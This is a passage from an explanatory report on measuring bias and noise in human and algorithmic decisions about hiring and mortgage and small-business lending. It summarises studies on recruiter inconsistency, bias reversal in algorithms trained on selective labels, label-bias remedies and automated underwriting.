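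Results on gender vary by country. *Bad Taste* reports that loan officers in Chile were 14.8 per cent less likely to approve requests from women than equivalent requests from men. Ayalew, Manian and Sheth (2024), in *Discrimination and Access to Capital*, randomised the owner's gender in 3,696 evaluations of Ethiopian businesses and found no effect, with enough precision to rule out a meaningful one. Brock and De Haas (2021) gave 334 Turkish loan officers real applications under randomly assigned male or female names. The officers approved men and women equally often but were 26 per cent more likely to demand a guarantor when the applicant was a woman, a difference that an auditor who saw only approval decisions would have missed.

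### Bias and noise

Among the officers in the mortgage experiment who heard from one client of each race, 694 answered only the white client and 624 answered only the Black client. Unless many officers prefer Black clients, most of these split replies are noise, including most of those that favored the white client. Noise here means variation between decisions on equal cases that has nothing to do with the client's group. The bias shows up only in the difference of 70 between the two counts.

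Officers were just as inconsistent when both clients were in the same credit category, with 34 per cent answering only one of the two emails. If the emails had gone to two unrelated officers, about 45 per cent of pairs would be expected to get only one answer, so the same officer a week later was only moderately more consistent than a stranger. Some of this inconsistency must come from full inboxes and holidays, since answering an email is hardly a considered judgement.

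Recruiters also disagree about the same résumé. In *Are recruiters better than a coin flip at judging resumes?*, Lerner and Bergman asked 76 technical recruiters to review about 30 engineers' résumés each, and paid them extra for accurate predictions. Two recruiters who read the same résumé agreed on whether to interview the candidate 64 per cent of the time. Because recruiters said yes to 62 per cent of candidates, they would have agreed 53 per cent of the time by chance (0.62² + 0.38²). Their estimates of the candidate's probability of passing a technical interview differed by 41 percentage points on average.

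Interviewing.io, which sells interview practice, published the study on its blog, and the candidates were its own users. *Recruiters’ Inferences of Applicant Personality Based on Resume Screening* (Cole, Feild and colleagues, 2008), a peer-reviewed paper on a narrower question, similarly found low agreement among 244 recruiters who inferred personality traits from entry-level résumés.

There is less evidence on whether recruiters make the same decision when they see a résumé again. The résumé company Kickresume showed recruiters some résumés twice. According to FMJ's *Research Finds That Recruiters Are Not Consistent When Reviewing Resumes*, they repeated a "yes" only 40 per cent of the time and a "no" 91 per cent of the time. The 40 per cent figure makes them look less consistent than they were, because these rates imply that they rejected most résumés, and a rare answer is less likely to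 be repeated by chance. Employee Benefit News' *Recruiters are choosing resumes more randomly than you think* notes that the study included only six recruiters.

Whether a mortgage application is approved depends partly on which loan officer the lender happens to assign. Jiang, Lee and Maingi (2026), in *Credit Without Proximity*, found that officers located near the borrower approve more applications, and that the loans perform no worse. UCLA Anderson Review puts the difference in approval rates at 0.64 percentage points for purchases and 2.86 for refinancing. Local officers may know something useful, so this difference isn't pure noise.

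Discretion can produce bias as well as noise. Monthly quotas leave loan officers less room for subjective judgement at the end of the month. *Using High-Frequency Evaluations to Estimate Discrimination* draws on this change to estimate that subjectivity accounts for at least half of the otherwise unexplained gap in approvals for Black applicants.

Noise has one advantage for applicants, which is that a person wrongly rejected by one recruiter may still be accepted by another. When Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed the 83,000 applications, employers' rejections looked independent of one another, whereas employers that used the same vendor's algorithm tended to reject the same people. The comparison is approximate, because the experimenters rarely sent the same résumé twice and Bommasani and colleagues had to match similar ones.

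### One reviewer's decision as a label

Disagreement between recruiters puts a minimum on their error rate, even when nobody knows the correct answers. If each résumé has a right answer and two recruiters disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. Lerner and Bergman's recruiters disagreed on 36 per cent of résumés, so their average error rate must have been at least 18 per cent.

Noise of this kind can make an audit show a gap between groups where there is none, even if the noise falls equally on everyone. Suppose a perfect algorithm is audited on 100 applicants from group A, of whom 60 are qualified, and 100 from group B, of whom 40 are qualified. A single reviewer labels them all and gets a random 20 per cent wrong among both the qualified and the unqualified applicants in each group.

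| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, and selected by the algorithm | 60 | 40 |
| Labelled qualified by the reviewer | 56 | 44 |
| Measured false positive rate | 12/44 (27%) | 8/56 (14%) |
| Measured false negative rate | 8/56 (14%) | 12/44 (27%) |

The auditor would conclude that the algorithm rejects qualified people from B about twice as often as those from A, although the algorithm makes no mistakes and the reviewer has no bias. The false gap arises because B has more unqualified applicants whom the reviewer can label as qualified by mistake, and fewer qualified ones, so a larger share of B's positive labels are wrong.

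Taking the majority vote of three reviewers instead of relying on one would cut the labels' error rate from 20 to about 10 per cent, and the false gap from 13 points to about 8, if the reviewers' mistakes were independent. Real recruiters share some tastes, so the improvement would probably be smaller. Recruiters in Lerner and Bergman's study, for example, were 35 per cent more likely to pick candidates who had worked at a well-known technology company.

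A single decision is weak evidence that a particular employer discriminates. Kline and Walters use Bayes' rule to estimate the probability that an employer discriminates, combining its callbacks with the share of employers who discriminate in the whole experiment. In one dataset, they put that share at about 17 per cent and estimated that at least 85 per cent of the employers who called back both of two white applicants and neither of two Black ones were discriminating. If a regulator investigated all of the employers with that callback pattern, up to 15 per cent of them might be innocent. With ten applications per job, a regulator could keep false accusations below 0.2 per cent of non-discriminating employers, but would catch only 7 to 10 per cent of the discriminating ones.

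Bias is easier to establish for a whole company. Kline and colleagues identified 23 of their 108 firms as discriminating against Black applicants, using a method that should be wrong about roughly one of the 23. This took some 900 applications to each of the 72 firms they covered throughout the study. Even at the 23 firms, they could show only that discrimination occurred in at least 20 per cent of jobs. Across all firms the minimum was 7 per cent, which Bommasani and colleagues compare with their own figure. Because it is a minimum, the true share may be much higher.

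An auditor who wants a human baseline therefore can't use the national average gap of 2.1 points. That figure is too low for the car dealers, too high for the engineering firms, and has the wrong sign for Lerner and Bergman's recruiters, who were 21 per cent more likely to pick Black or Hispanic candidates than others with similar résumés. The baseline has to come from hundreds of decisions by the organisation under audit.

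## Does an algorithm trained on biased decisions copy the bias?

An organisation's past decisions can serve as a human baseline, but they are also the easiest data to train an algorithm on. Many people expect "bias in, bias out", meaning that an algorithm trained on the decisions of biased recruiters will be biased too. An auditor who believed this would hardly need to test the algorithm, because evidence about the recruiters would be enough to judge it.

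An algorithm trained on biased decisions sometimes copies the bias. In the 1980s St George's, a London medical school, sorted applicants with a program trained on files from earlier admissions rounds. According to *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), the program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, and the British Medical Journal noted that the program was "merely reflecting that already in the system".

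Hiding people's group from an algorithm doesn't reliably stop it from copying bias. In *De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions*, Tenev (2024) used about 2.07 million US mortgage applications from 2018, in which lenders had denied 9.5 per cent of Hispanic or Latino applicants. Tenev changed randomly chosen approvals in this group to denials, raising the group's denial rate in the training data to 19.3 per cent. A model trained on the altered decisions, without access to ethnicity, denied 17.3 per cent of Hispanic or Latino applicants. The false denials had nothing in common except the applicants' ethnicity, so the model must have partly inferred it from variables such as location, income and property type. Because the model used only permitted variables, an auditor who checked only whether ethnicity was an input would wrongly clear it.

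### What the algorithm learns to predict

Both of these algorithms predicted a human decision. Rambachan and Roth showed in *Bias In, Bias Out* (2020) that the slogan can fail when an algorithm predicts something other than a human decision.

Suppose groups A and B each send an employer 100 applicants, all with the same CV, and 40 in each group would succeed in the job. The recruiters interview everyone, but their impressions are not recorded in the files. In each group, 20 people make a strong impression, of whom 18 would succeed; 40 make a moderate impression, of whom 18 would succeed; and 40 make a weak impression, of whom 4 would succeed. The recruiters hire everyone from A who makes a strong or moderate impression, but only those from B who make a strong one.

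| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would succeed if hired | 40 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Hired | 60 | 20 |
| Hired and successful | 36 | 18 |
| Prediction of an algorithm trained on who was hired | 60% | 20% |
| Prediction of an algorithm trained on success among those hired | 60% | 90% |
| Prediction of an algorithm trained on "hired and successful", with everyone else counted as a failure | 36% | 18% |

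An algorithm trained on the hiring decisions favours A, which fits the slogan, but one trained on how the hires performed favours B, because the few people from B who got in were exceptional. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. The recruiters' prejudice causes it. If they had applied the same standard to both groups, the two predictions in each row would be equal.

The general argument is short. Among people with a given CV, the success rate of those hired is

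μ + E[U | U ≥ T],

where μ is the success rate of all applicants with that CV, U is what the recruiters' private information adds to or subtracts from an applicant's chances, and T is the level of U they require. A more prejudiced recruiter sets a higher T for group B. The average U of the people hired from B then rises or stays the same, and so does the algorithm's estimate for the whole group. In the example μ is 40 per cent, and selection adds 20 points for A and 50 for B.

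Bias reversal doesn't make the algorithm accurate. Its estimate for B is further from the truth than its estimate for A, and an employer who used it to hire everyone from B would find that 40 per cent succeeded, not 90. Rambachan and Roth prove only that the algorithm treats B more favourably than it would have if the recruiters had been fair. If B had looked worse on paper to begin with, the algorithm might still prefer A.

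The last row of the table matters because employers often have no performance records for people they rejected, and it is easy to fill the gap with zeros. Doing so makes the recruiters' rejections look like failures, so the bias comes back. Pymetrics does something fairly similar when it contrasts an employer's chosen employees with random profiles, though its models can copy a preference only if it shows up in how people play the games.

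Rambachan and Roth tested the theory on records of more than 350,000 police searches in New York from 2008 to 2013. Prejudice in policing produces more labels for Black pedestrians, because biased officers search them on weaker suspicion. Those searches find contraband less often, which makes Black pedestrians look less risky to an algorithm trained on the results. To vary the bias, Rambachan and Roth deleted searches below a threshold of predicted risk, and set the threshold lower for Black pedestrians than for white ones. They treated the officers' stated reasons for each stop as the private information and withheld them from the final models. As the simulated bias grew, the model trained on what searches found placed fewer Black pedestrians in the riskier half, while models trained on whom the police searched, or on "searched and carrying contraband", placed more of them there. The searches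 were real, but the bias was artificial and had exactly the form that the theory assumes.

### When the reversal fails

Bias reversal depends on three conditions. First, outcomes exist only for people the decision-maker accepted (a problem called selective labels). Second, the decision-maker is prejudiced, meaning they hold one group to a higher standard. Third, the decision-maker has useful information that is missing from the data.

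If the employer had hired all 200 applicants and recorded how they did, the algorithm would have learned the true rate of 40 per cent for both groups. It would also have learned 40 per cent for both if the recruiters had seen only the CVs, because anyone they hired would then have been typical of applicants with the same CV.

The condition about prejudice is easier to overlook, because recruiters can disadvantage a group without holding it to a higher standard. Suppose they find people from group B hard to assess and hire 20 of them more or less at random. About 8 of the 20 succeed, so the algorithm learns a success rate of 40 per cent for B and 60 per cent for A, and it reproduces the disadvantage. Rambachan and Roth acknowledge that stereotypes, or judgements that are noisier for one group, may lead to different conclusions.

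They also assume that someone measures performance without bias. In the example, supervisors who overlooked a third of the successes in group B would record 12 successes out of 20, or 60 per cent, which would exactly cancel the reversal. If they overlooked half, B would score 45 per cent and the algorithm would prefer A. In hiring, this is probably the weakest of the assumptions, because the people who rate performance often work alongside the people who recruit.

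The law may also forbid the algorithm to use group membership. If other variables reveal the group almost perfectly, the ban changes little and the reversal still occurs. Otherwise the recruiters' prejudice can help either group. Suppose nearly everyone in A has a certain degree and few people in B do. If prejudiced recruiters turn away the weaker degree-holders from B, the remaining degree-holders look better on average, and most of the benefit goes to A.

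An auditor therefore can't predict the direction of an algorithm's bias from evidence of the recruiters' bias alone. The auditor also needs to know what the algorithm learned to predict, whose outcomes were in the data and who measured them.

### Noise as an accidental experiment

Inconsistency makes a recruiter's decisions poor labels, but it can also make them better training data. If a biased recruiter always rejects a certain kind of candidate, the employer has no evidence of how those candidates would have performed. But if the recruiter sometimes accepts one because of a good mood or a sunny day, the employer can see how that person performs.

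Cowgill (2019), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines*, models this idea. A recruiter repeatedly chooses one of two candidates for an interview. One candidate is of a stronger type, which passes the interview with probability p₁, and the other is of a weaker type, which passes with probability p₀. The recruiter is prejudiced in favour of the weaker type, but random influences sometimes lead the recruiter to pick the stronger candidate. This happens in a share q of the choices, and Cowgill assumes that q is at most a half.

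An engineer then trains an algorithm on a record that contains 1 for each candidate who had an interview and passed, and 0 for everyone else. With enough data, its predictions approach qp₁ for the stronger type and (1 − q)p₀ for the weaker. The algorithm always picks the type with the higher prediction, so it picks the stronger type if

q > p₀ / (p₀ + p₁).

Suppose the stronger type passes 60 per cent of the time and the weaker type 30 per cent. The algorithm then favours the stronger candidate only if the recruiter picks that candidate more than one third of the time. If the recruiter does so 40 per cent of the time, the predictions are 0.24 for the stronger candidate and 0.18 for the weaker. The algorithm therefore chooses the stronger candidate every time, and the pass rate rises from 42 to 60 per cent. If the recruiter picks the stronger candidate only 20 per cent of the time, the predictions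 are 0.12 and 0.24, and the algorithm always chooses the weaker candidate. The pass rate falls from 36 to 30 per cent because the algorithm copies the recruiter's prejudice and removes the occasions when the recruiter picked the stronger candidate.

Less noise is needed when the prejudice hides a larger difference in quality. If the stronger type passed 90 per cent of the time, the noise threshold would fall from a third to a quarter.

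Removing the bias completely is much harder. In the example with q at 40 per cent, the algorithm rates the stronger type 1.33 times as highly as the weaker one (0.24/0.18), but the true ratio is 2. The ratios match only when q is a half, meaning the recruiter chose at random, which employers don't do. With only two types, the understated ratio does no harm. In a real applicant pool, disadvantaged candidates would lose any close contest because of it.

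This is compatible with Rambachan and Roth's finding that training on "accepted and successful" passes the bias on. Greater prejudice lowers q, which lowers the algorithm's prediction for the stronger type, as their result implies. Cowgill asks a different question, which is whether the algorithm still does better than the recruiter. It can, because the record also reflects how often each type passes.

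Noise in how recruiters select candidates does not correct every bias in how interviewers judge them. If interviewers failed more than half of the candidates of the stronger type who deserved to pass, the algorithm in the example would prefer the weaker type even if the recruiter had chosen at random. Cowgill's model also assumes that this noise is unrelated to a candidate's quality. Cowgill suggests that recruiters may be noisy enough about college grades for an algorithm to correct their mistakes, but too consistent about race or gender.

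Judging an algorithm by its agreement with past records can be misleading. If recruiters are biased but perfectly consistent, the algorithm fits the records very well and copies the bias. It fits badly when recruiters are both biased and noisy, even though that is when it can improve on their decisions most.

### An experiment with software engineers

Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, tested these ideas at a large company that was hiring software engineers. The company had trained an algorithm on several hundred thousand applications from the previous four years. An application counted as a success if the candidate had received a job offer. All others counted as failures, including those from candidates who were never interviewed. Nobody adjusted the algorithm for fairness or for the missing outcomes.

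The algorithm then scored about 40,000 new applicants and approved roughly 800 whose estimated chance of an offer was at least 10 per cent. A random half of the 800 went straight to an interview. The other half and everyone the algorithm had not approved went to the company's human screeners as usual. The interviewers did not know about the experiment.

The screeners chose to interview about 50 per cent of the approved candidates they saw, and another 20 per cent or so withdrew. The random overrides added interviews for the remaining 30 per cent, whom the screeners would have rejected. Of these extra candidates, 37 per cent passed, so the overrides led to about 11 extra offers per 100 approved candidates. Cowgill reports that the extra candidates were 14 per cent more likely to pass than those whom both the algorithm and the screeners had chosen, and 18 per cent more likely to accept an offer.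 Once hired, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive, measured by lines of code added and deleted. Interviewers rated the algorithm's picks higher on leadership and cultural fit, but no higher on general aptitude.

The algorithm also increased the hiring of candidates the screeners tended to pass over. Cowgill lists women, racial minorities, graduates of less prestigious colleges, and applicants without referrals or previous experience, and attributes the gains in quality to these non-traditional candidates. As the model predicts, the effects were strongest for candidates whom screeners had been unlikely to choose but had judged inconsistently.

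This is good evidence that an algorithm trained on a biased process can find capable people whom the process rejects. Random assignment rules out the explanation that the algorithm's picks were luckier, and interviewers who did not know about the experiment had no reason to favour them. The evidence that noise was the reason is weaker, because the 2020 paper is an unfinished draft whose sections on the role of noise and on differences between candidates are headings with no text. The experiment also covered only one job in one location, and the company made offers to everyone who passed, so one candidate's offer did not displace another's. The algorithm could unlearn only the screeners' bias. If the interviewers were also biased, their offers would have passed that bias on to the algorithm.

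In the experiment, the algorithm's weights often had the opposite sign to its effects. It could mark inexperienced candidates down and still help them, if the screeners had marked them down more. An auditor who read the weights in the code without knowing how the screeners behaved could therefore be wrong about whether the algorithm helped or hurt these candidates.

### Biased predictions from unbiased labels

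An algorithm can also be biased when it is trained on unbiased labels. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, studied 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20. They converted the CVs, essays, references and transcripts into embeddings, long lists of numbers a language model produces to represent a text. Treating the officers' scores as correct, they trained a model to predict them from the embeddings, without giving it the applicants' gender as an input.

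Isley and colleagues tested the model on a male and a female version of each application, which they made by changing names, pronouns and other cues. The male version scored 0.67 points lower on average, even though the model had learned from the original scores. They think the embeddings had missed something that the officers valued and that was more common among women, so the model used signs of gender as a substitute. When they gave the model more information about applicants' past performance, the gap almost vanished, so the officers' scores probably weren't biased against men.

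They suggest that the same thing may have happened at Amazon, whose experimental hiring algorithm penalised CVs containing the word "women's". Most commentators blamed biased hiring records, but an algorithm that lacked job-relevant information correlated with gender could have done the same. Nobody can tell which explanation is right without Amazon's data.

Isley and colleagues next added a known bias to the labels, raising men's scores by an average of b points and lowering women's by the same amount. The gap between the male and female versions then followed the formula

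gap = −0.67 + 2b × 0.912,

where 0.912 measures how strongly the rewriting changed the gender that the embeddings implied. At b = 1 the male version scored about 1.15 points higher. The formula also implies that the gap is zero when b is about 0.37. At that point the labels favour men by more than 0.7 points, but the two errors cancel, and an auditor who compared male and female versions would find nothing wrong.

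Language models that employers use without training them on their own decisions don't consistently copy human bias either. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) found that such models favour female and Black candidates and penalise disabled ones. The effects were small in models trained only on ordinary text, and much larger after further training to follow human norms and preferences. Employers in correspondence experiments have discriminated against both Black and disabled applicants, so the models reproduce the bias against disabled applicants but reverse the bias against Black applicants.

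### Removing the bias

Isley and colleagues compared several remedies. One was to redact names, pronouns and similar cues, but a second model could still tell a man's redacted application from a woman's 81 per cent of the time when shown one of each. Another was to average the predictions for the male and female versions of each application. This guarantees a gap of zero, but it penalised women when the labels were fair, because the model's preference for women had been a proxy for real merit.

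Their own remedy, called rubric embeddings, replaces the general-purpose embeddings with a list of criteria that experts consider relevant. They worked with the admissions staff to draw up 396 measures, such as grades in particular courses, seniority at work and the strength of references, and had a language model score every application on them. Models trained on these scores showed almost no gap between male and female versions. When used to select the top fifth of applicants, these models also admitted more women and better applicants than the alternatives did at every level of added bias. With the general-purpose embeddings, the share of women admitted fell to nearly zero at the highest level.

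The test was favourable because the people who helped write the rubric work for the programme whose scores served as the truth, so the rubric probably covered most of what the scores depended on. A recruiter's idea of a good employee may be harder to write down. Isley and colleagues also warn that biased labels can distort the weight on a legitimate criterion. If women do more public service, for example, labels that undervalue women may lead the model to give public service too little weight.

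Tenev's earlier comparison on mortgage data shows how much the choice of remedy depends on the form of the bias. Averaging each applicant's predictions as Hispanic and as non-Hispanic cut the denial rate for Hispanic applicants from 17.3 to 13.5 per cent, and using the more favourable prediction cut it to 13.6. Penalising the model for any association between its predictions and ethnicity cut the rate to 10.9 per cent, close to the original 9.5. An auditor who looked only at denial rates would have ranked this method first, but it was the worst at recovering the lenders' original decisions. It denied more non-Hispanic applicants whom lenders had approved and fewer of the applicants they had denied.

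In a second simulation, Tenev placed the false denials in the neighbourhoods with the most Hispanic residents, to imitate lenders who avoid an area because of who lives there. Taking the more favourable prediction now left two-thirds of the false denials of Hispanic applicants in place, because the model learned to deny everyone in those areas. Averaging over counties as well as ethnicity worked much better, but a lender would do this only if it already suspected its loan officers of discriminating by location.

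## Do lending algorithms treat groups more equally than loan officers?

In the US mortgage market, an algorithm and a person assess most applications one after the other, which makes them easier to compare than in fields where one has replaced the other. Which of them treats groups more equally depends on whether we compare who gets a loan, what borrowers pay for it, or which borrowers a lender reaches.

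### Mortgage approvals

Most US mortgages go through the programmes of government-backed institutions. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy loans from lenders, and the Federal Housing Administration (FHA) insures loans. Each of the three supplies an automated underwriting system, software that estimates the risk of default and checks whether the loan meets the programme's rules. The software uses facts such as the applicant's credit history, debts, savings and down payment. It is not allowed to use race, or a stand-in for race such as the neighbourhood.

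Lenders don't have to follow the algorithm's recommendation. An underwriter makes the final decision and may reject an applicant the algorithm approved if the income documents don't check out, or overlook an old missed payment if the applicant has a good explanation.

Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, use the software's recommendations as a reference standard for the lenders, so that here the people are under audit. Slightly simplified, their model is

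software's decision = g(X, u)

lender's decision = h(X, u, w, r) + error,

where X stands for the risk factors that the researchers can see, u for further factors that the software considers but the researchers can't see, w for anything else the lender takes into account, and r for race. Since g does not contain r, racial gaps in the recommendations can only come from X and u. If lenders reject more Black than white applicants with the same recommendation, the cause could be w, a stricter view of X or u, or race itself.

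They had confidential data on nearly nine million applications from 2018 and 2019. Lenders rejected 18 per cent of Black applicants and 8 per cent of white ones. The approval rates were therefore 82 and 92 per cent, an impact ratio of 0.89, which passes the four-fifths rule. The table shows how the gap in rejection rates shrinks as the comparison becomes more exact.

| Gap with white applicants, in percentage points | Black | Hispanic |
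|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 9 | 3.1 |
| Same software recommendation | 4.3 | 2 |
| Also similar in credit score, debt, down payment, income and loan size, at the same lender | 2 | 1 |

For Asian applicants, the last figure is 1.4 points. Bhutta and colleagues compare these results with a well-known 1990s study that used similarly detailed files and found an unexplained gap of about 8 points for Black and Hispanic applicants.

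Even the remaining 2-point gap may not be due to discrimination. When Bhutta and colleagues applied the same controls to the software's recommendations, they found that the software was still 1.5 points less likely to recommend Black applicants than similar white applicants. The software isn't given applicants' race, so the two groups must differ in something missing from the researchers' data, such as savings.

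Bhutta and colleagues also measured how strict each of the 100 largest lenders was with white applicants. Stricter lenders had larger unexplained gaps for Black applicants (a correlation of 0.63), and the least strict had almost none. The researchers infer that strict lenders hold everyone to higher standards on factors missing from the data, and that fewer minority applicants meet those standards. Strict lenders' loans did perform better, which fits this explanation. But underwriters who reject more people also have more opportunities to discriminate, which could produce the same correlation. The correlation was as strong for Asian applicants (0.65), although the software showed almost no hidden difference in risk between them and white applicants. For Asian applicants, the researchers' explanation therefore has to depend on something that lenders check and the software doesn't.

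If prejudiced underwriters caused the remaining gap, it should be smaller at fintech lenders, which automate more of the process. Bhutta and colleagues found that it was, if anything, larger. *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market*, which uses different data, instead finds smaller gaps in access to credit where lenders use automated underwriting, though this is only an association because lenders choose how much to automate. It also reports gaps even between otherwise identical applicants who dealt with the same loan officer.

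*Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) estimated much larger gaps in rejection rates, of 7 to 10 percentage points. Bhutta and colleagues point out that this estimate doesn't account for credit scores. Black applicants' scores average about 40 points lower than white applicants', so credit history probably explains much of the difference between the two studies.

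The smaller estimate therefore depends on accepting credit scores and debts as fair grounds for rejection. If someone lost a job because of an employer's discrimination and then fell behind on a loan, the resulting low score counts as ordinary risk. Bhutta and colleagues acknowledge this and ask only whether lenders add to earlier harms by treating equally qualified applicants differently.

Their benchmark also depends on the lender's records being accurate. If a loan officer gives a Black applicant less help in documenting a second job, the applicant's recorded income will be too low, the ratio of debt payments to income will be too high, and a rejection will look justified. Bhutta and colleagues looked for this in a survey of borrowers and found that minority borrowers were no more likely than white ones to report a higher income than the lender had recorded. But the survey covered only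 people who got a mortgage, so it may have missed the applicants whom bad paperwork hurt most. The survey also suggested that lenders gave minority borrowers poorer service, and lenders often attributed the unexplained rejections to incomplete applications or facts they couldn't verify.

### Mortgage prices

Bartlett and colleagues have a neater test for interest rates. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac take over the risk of default in return for a fee that depends on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the property's value. The lender therefore has no credit-risk reason to charge different rates to two borrowers in the same fee bracket.

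Black and Latino borrowers nevertheless paid more, at a total cost of over $450 million a year. The gap at fintech lenders was about the same as at other lenders on loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, but smaller on FHA loans from 2009 to 2015 and on FHA refinancing in 2018 and 2019.

An earlier draft, summarised in NBER's *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending* (2019), reported results more favourable to the algorithms. Minority borrowers paid 7.9 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) more on home purchases overall but 5.3 more at fintechs, which discriminated about 40 per cent less than face-to-face lenders. In-person lenders rejected minority applicants about 6 per cent more often than comparable non-minority applicants, while algorithmic lenders showed no difference. The published version's findings for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac loans are a reason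 not to quote the 40 per cent figure as the final result.

There is good reason to expect automation to make approvals more equal than it makes prices. A lender loses money by turning away a borrower whose default someone else will cover, so a lender that automates for profit will tend to stop doing it. But lenders make money by overcharging borrowers who are unlikely to shop around. The draft suggested that both kinds of lender might be doing this, and an algorithm that sets prices to maximise profit could learn to do it without any prejudice.

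Other economists doubt that the price gap is real. US borrowers can usually pay an upfront sum, called "discount points", to get a lower interest rate. Suppose a lender offers everyone a choice between 6 per cent interest with an upfront payment and 6.25 per cent without one. If 60 of 100 white borrowers and 40 of 100 Black borrowers choose to pay upfront, their average rates will be 6.10 and 6.15 per cent. An auditor who compares only rates will report a gap of 5 basis points, although the lender offered everyone the same choice. *Do Lenders Still Discriminate?* calls this the "menu problem" and argues that it makes some methods of detecting discrimination unreliable.

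Bhutta and Hizmo (2021), in *Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?*, combined data on rates, points and fees. They found racial gaps in interest rates, but differences in points offset them, and minority and white borrowers faced identical schedules of points and rates. In later data from 2018 and 2019, Bhutta and colleagues found unexplained rate gaps of only 1 basis point for Black borrowers and 2 for Hispanic borrowers, or a dollar or two a month on a $200,000 loan. *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* also reports cost gaps of nearly zero, though the gaps were slightly larger with automated underwriting.

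The evidence against a large price gap is therefore fairly strong, at least for borrowers who get a loan, but it doesn't explain why the groups choose differently. Black borrowers may have less cash to pay upfront, or loan officers may explain the option to them less often. Either could be true even if both groups have the same schedule on paper.

### Access to small business loans

The US Paycheck Protection Program (PPP) lent about $800 billion to small businesses during the pandemic. Private lenders made the loans, but the government fixed each loan's size and terms and guaranteed it in full, so lenders had no credit risk to assess. They had far more applications than they could handle, and they could choose which ones to process first.

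In *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024) compared lenders with different degrees of automation. They mostly inferred business owners' race from their names and locations. Black-owned firms received 26.5 per cent of the loans from fintechs, 6.2 per cent of those from the four largest banks, and 3.3 per cent of those from small banks, where staff did much of the work by hand.

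Much of Black-owned firms' greater use of fintech lenders has nothing to do with prejudice. Automated lenders can afford to make smaller loans and don't need a branch nearby, and both help Black-owned firms. These firms were 40 percentage points more likely than others to have borrowed from a fintech, but the gap fell to 12.1 points after Howell and colleagues allowed for location, loan size, industry and similar characteristics.

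A better test came from several smaller banks that handed their loan processing to a software provider partway through the programme. Their share of loans to Black-owned firms rose by 6 percentage points relative to similar banks that didn't switch, from a starting point of 4.4 per cent. After the same kinds of adjustments, the rise was 4.3 points. It was larger in places with more anti-Black prejudice, which Howell and colleagues measured using racist Google searches, tests of bias, housing segregation and other indicators. This suggests that the software replaced some biased decisions by staff.

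These figures count loans, so they can't show whether the banks approved more Black-owned firms or attracted more of them. To study approvals, Howell and colleagues used data from Lendio, an online marketplace that sent about 280,000 completed applications to banks and fintechs almost at random. Fintechs treated Black-owned firms the same as others, but conventional lenders were 3.9 percentage points less likely to lend to them.

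*Applications or Approvals* (Chernenko, Kaplan and colleagues, 2022) reached a different conclusion, using a Federal Reserve survey in which over 15,000 small businesses reported their owners' race, where they had applied and whether they got the loan. Black-owned firms were 9.9 percentage points less likely than similar white-owned firms to apply to a bank, and 7.8 points more likely to apply to a fintech. Among applicants, their approval rate was 7.4 points lower at banks and 8.4 points lower at fintechs. On these figures, automation drew in applicants who avoided banks but did not improve their chances of approval.

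Chernenko and colleagues offer a plausible way to reconcile the results. Lendio checked that each application was complete before sending it on. Firms in the survey had to work out the permitted loan amount and find the right documents themselves, and Black-owned firms more often said they hadn't applied because the process was too confusing. A fintech's software may treat complete applications equally but still turn away more Black-owned firms because more of their applications are incomplete.

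The Lendio data are better evidence of how lenders treat equal applications, because Lendio routed applications to lenders almost at random. The survey is closer to what ordinary applicants experienced, but its firms chose their own lenders, and those that tried a fintech after a bank refused them may have had weaker paperwork. Both studies provide little evidence about algorithms that predict default, because PPP lenders had no default risk to predict.

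### Better predictions and unequal gains

When lenders do bear the risk, a more accurate algorithm can widen the gap between groups. Fuster and colleagues (2022) studied the effect of replacing a traditional model of mortgage default with machine learning. According to *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026), they found larger differences in credit outcomes both between and within racial groups. The main reason was the new model's flexibility in finding patterns, not any input that resembled race. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) adds that the predictions were more accurate on average.

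For example, an older model might give 100 white and 100 Black borrowers the same 10 per cent risk of default. A more flexible model, using the same data, picks up a combination of debts and savings that the older one couldn't represent. Half of the 200 borrowers turn out to have a 5 per cent risk and the other half a 15 per cent risk, and the safer half contains 60 white and 40 Black borrowers. The average predicted risk is now 9 per cent for white borrowers and 11 per cent for Black borrowers.

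A lender that accepts risks of up to 8 per cent would reject everyone under the older model and accept 60 white and 40 Black borrowers under the new one. Both groups gain, but white borrowers gain more. If the limit is 12 per cent, the lender would accept everyone under the older model and reject 40 white and 60 Black borrowers under the new one. A lender could also accept all 200 and charge the riskier half more, which would widen the gap in prices and leave approvals equal. This may be why Bhutta and colleagues can cite the same study as evidence that better models could slightly *reduce* gaps in rejections.

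People's predictions can also go wrong because their employer rewards the wrong thing. Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending*, studied loan examiners at a British high-cost lender. The examiners were biased against immigrants and older applicants when judged by the firm's long-run profits, but not when judged by the short-run measure the firm used to assess their performance. They seem to have been responding to the firm's incentives. An algorithm trained to predict the short-run measure would probably repeat their bias, while one trained to predict long-run profit might remove it.

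### Language models as underwriters

Language models such as those behind ChatGPT don't predict a fixed outcome, such as default, unless a lender trains them to. Researchers have mostly tested them by asking them to decide on invented or altered applications, much as correspondence experiments test employers.

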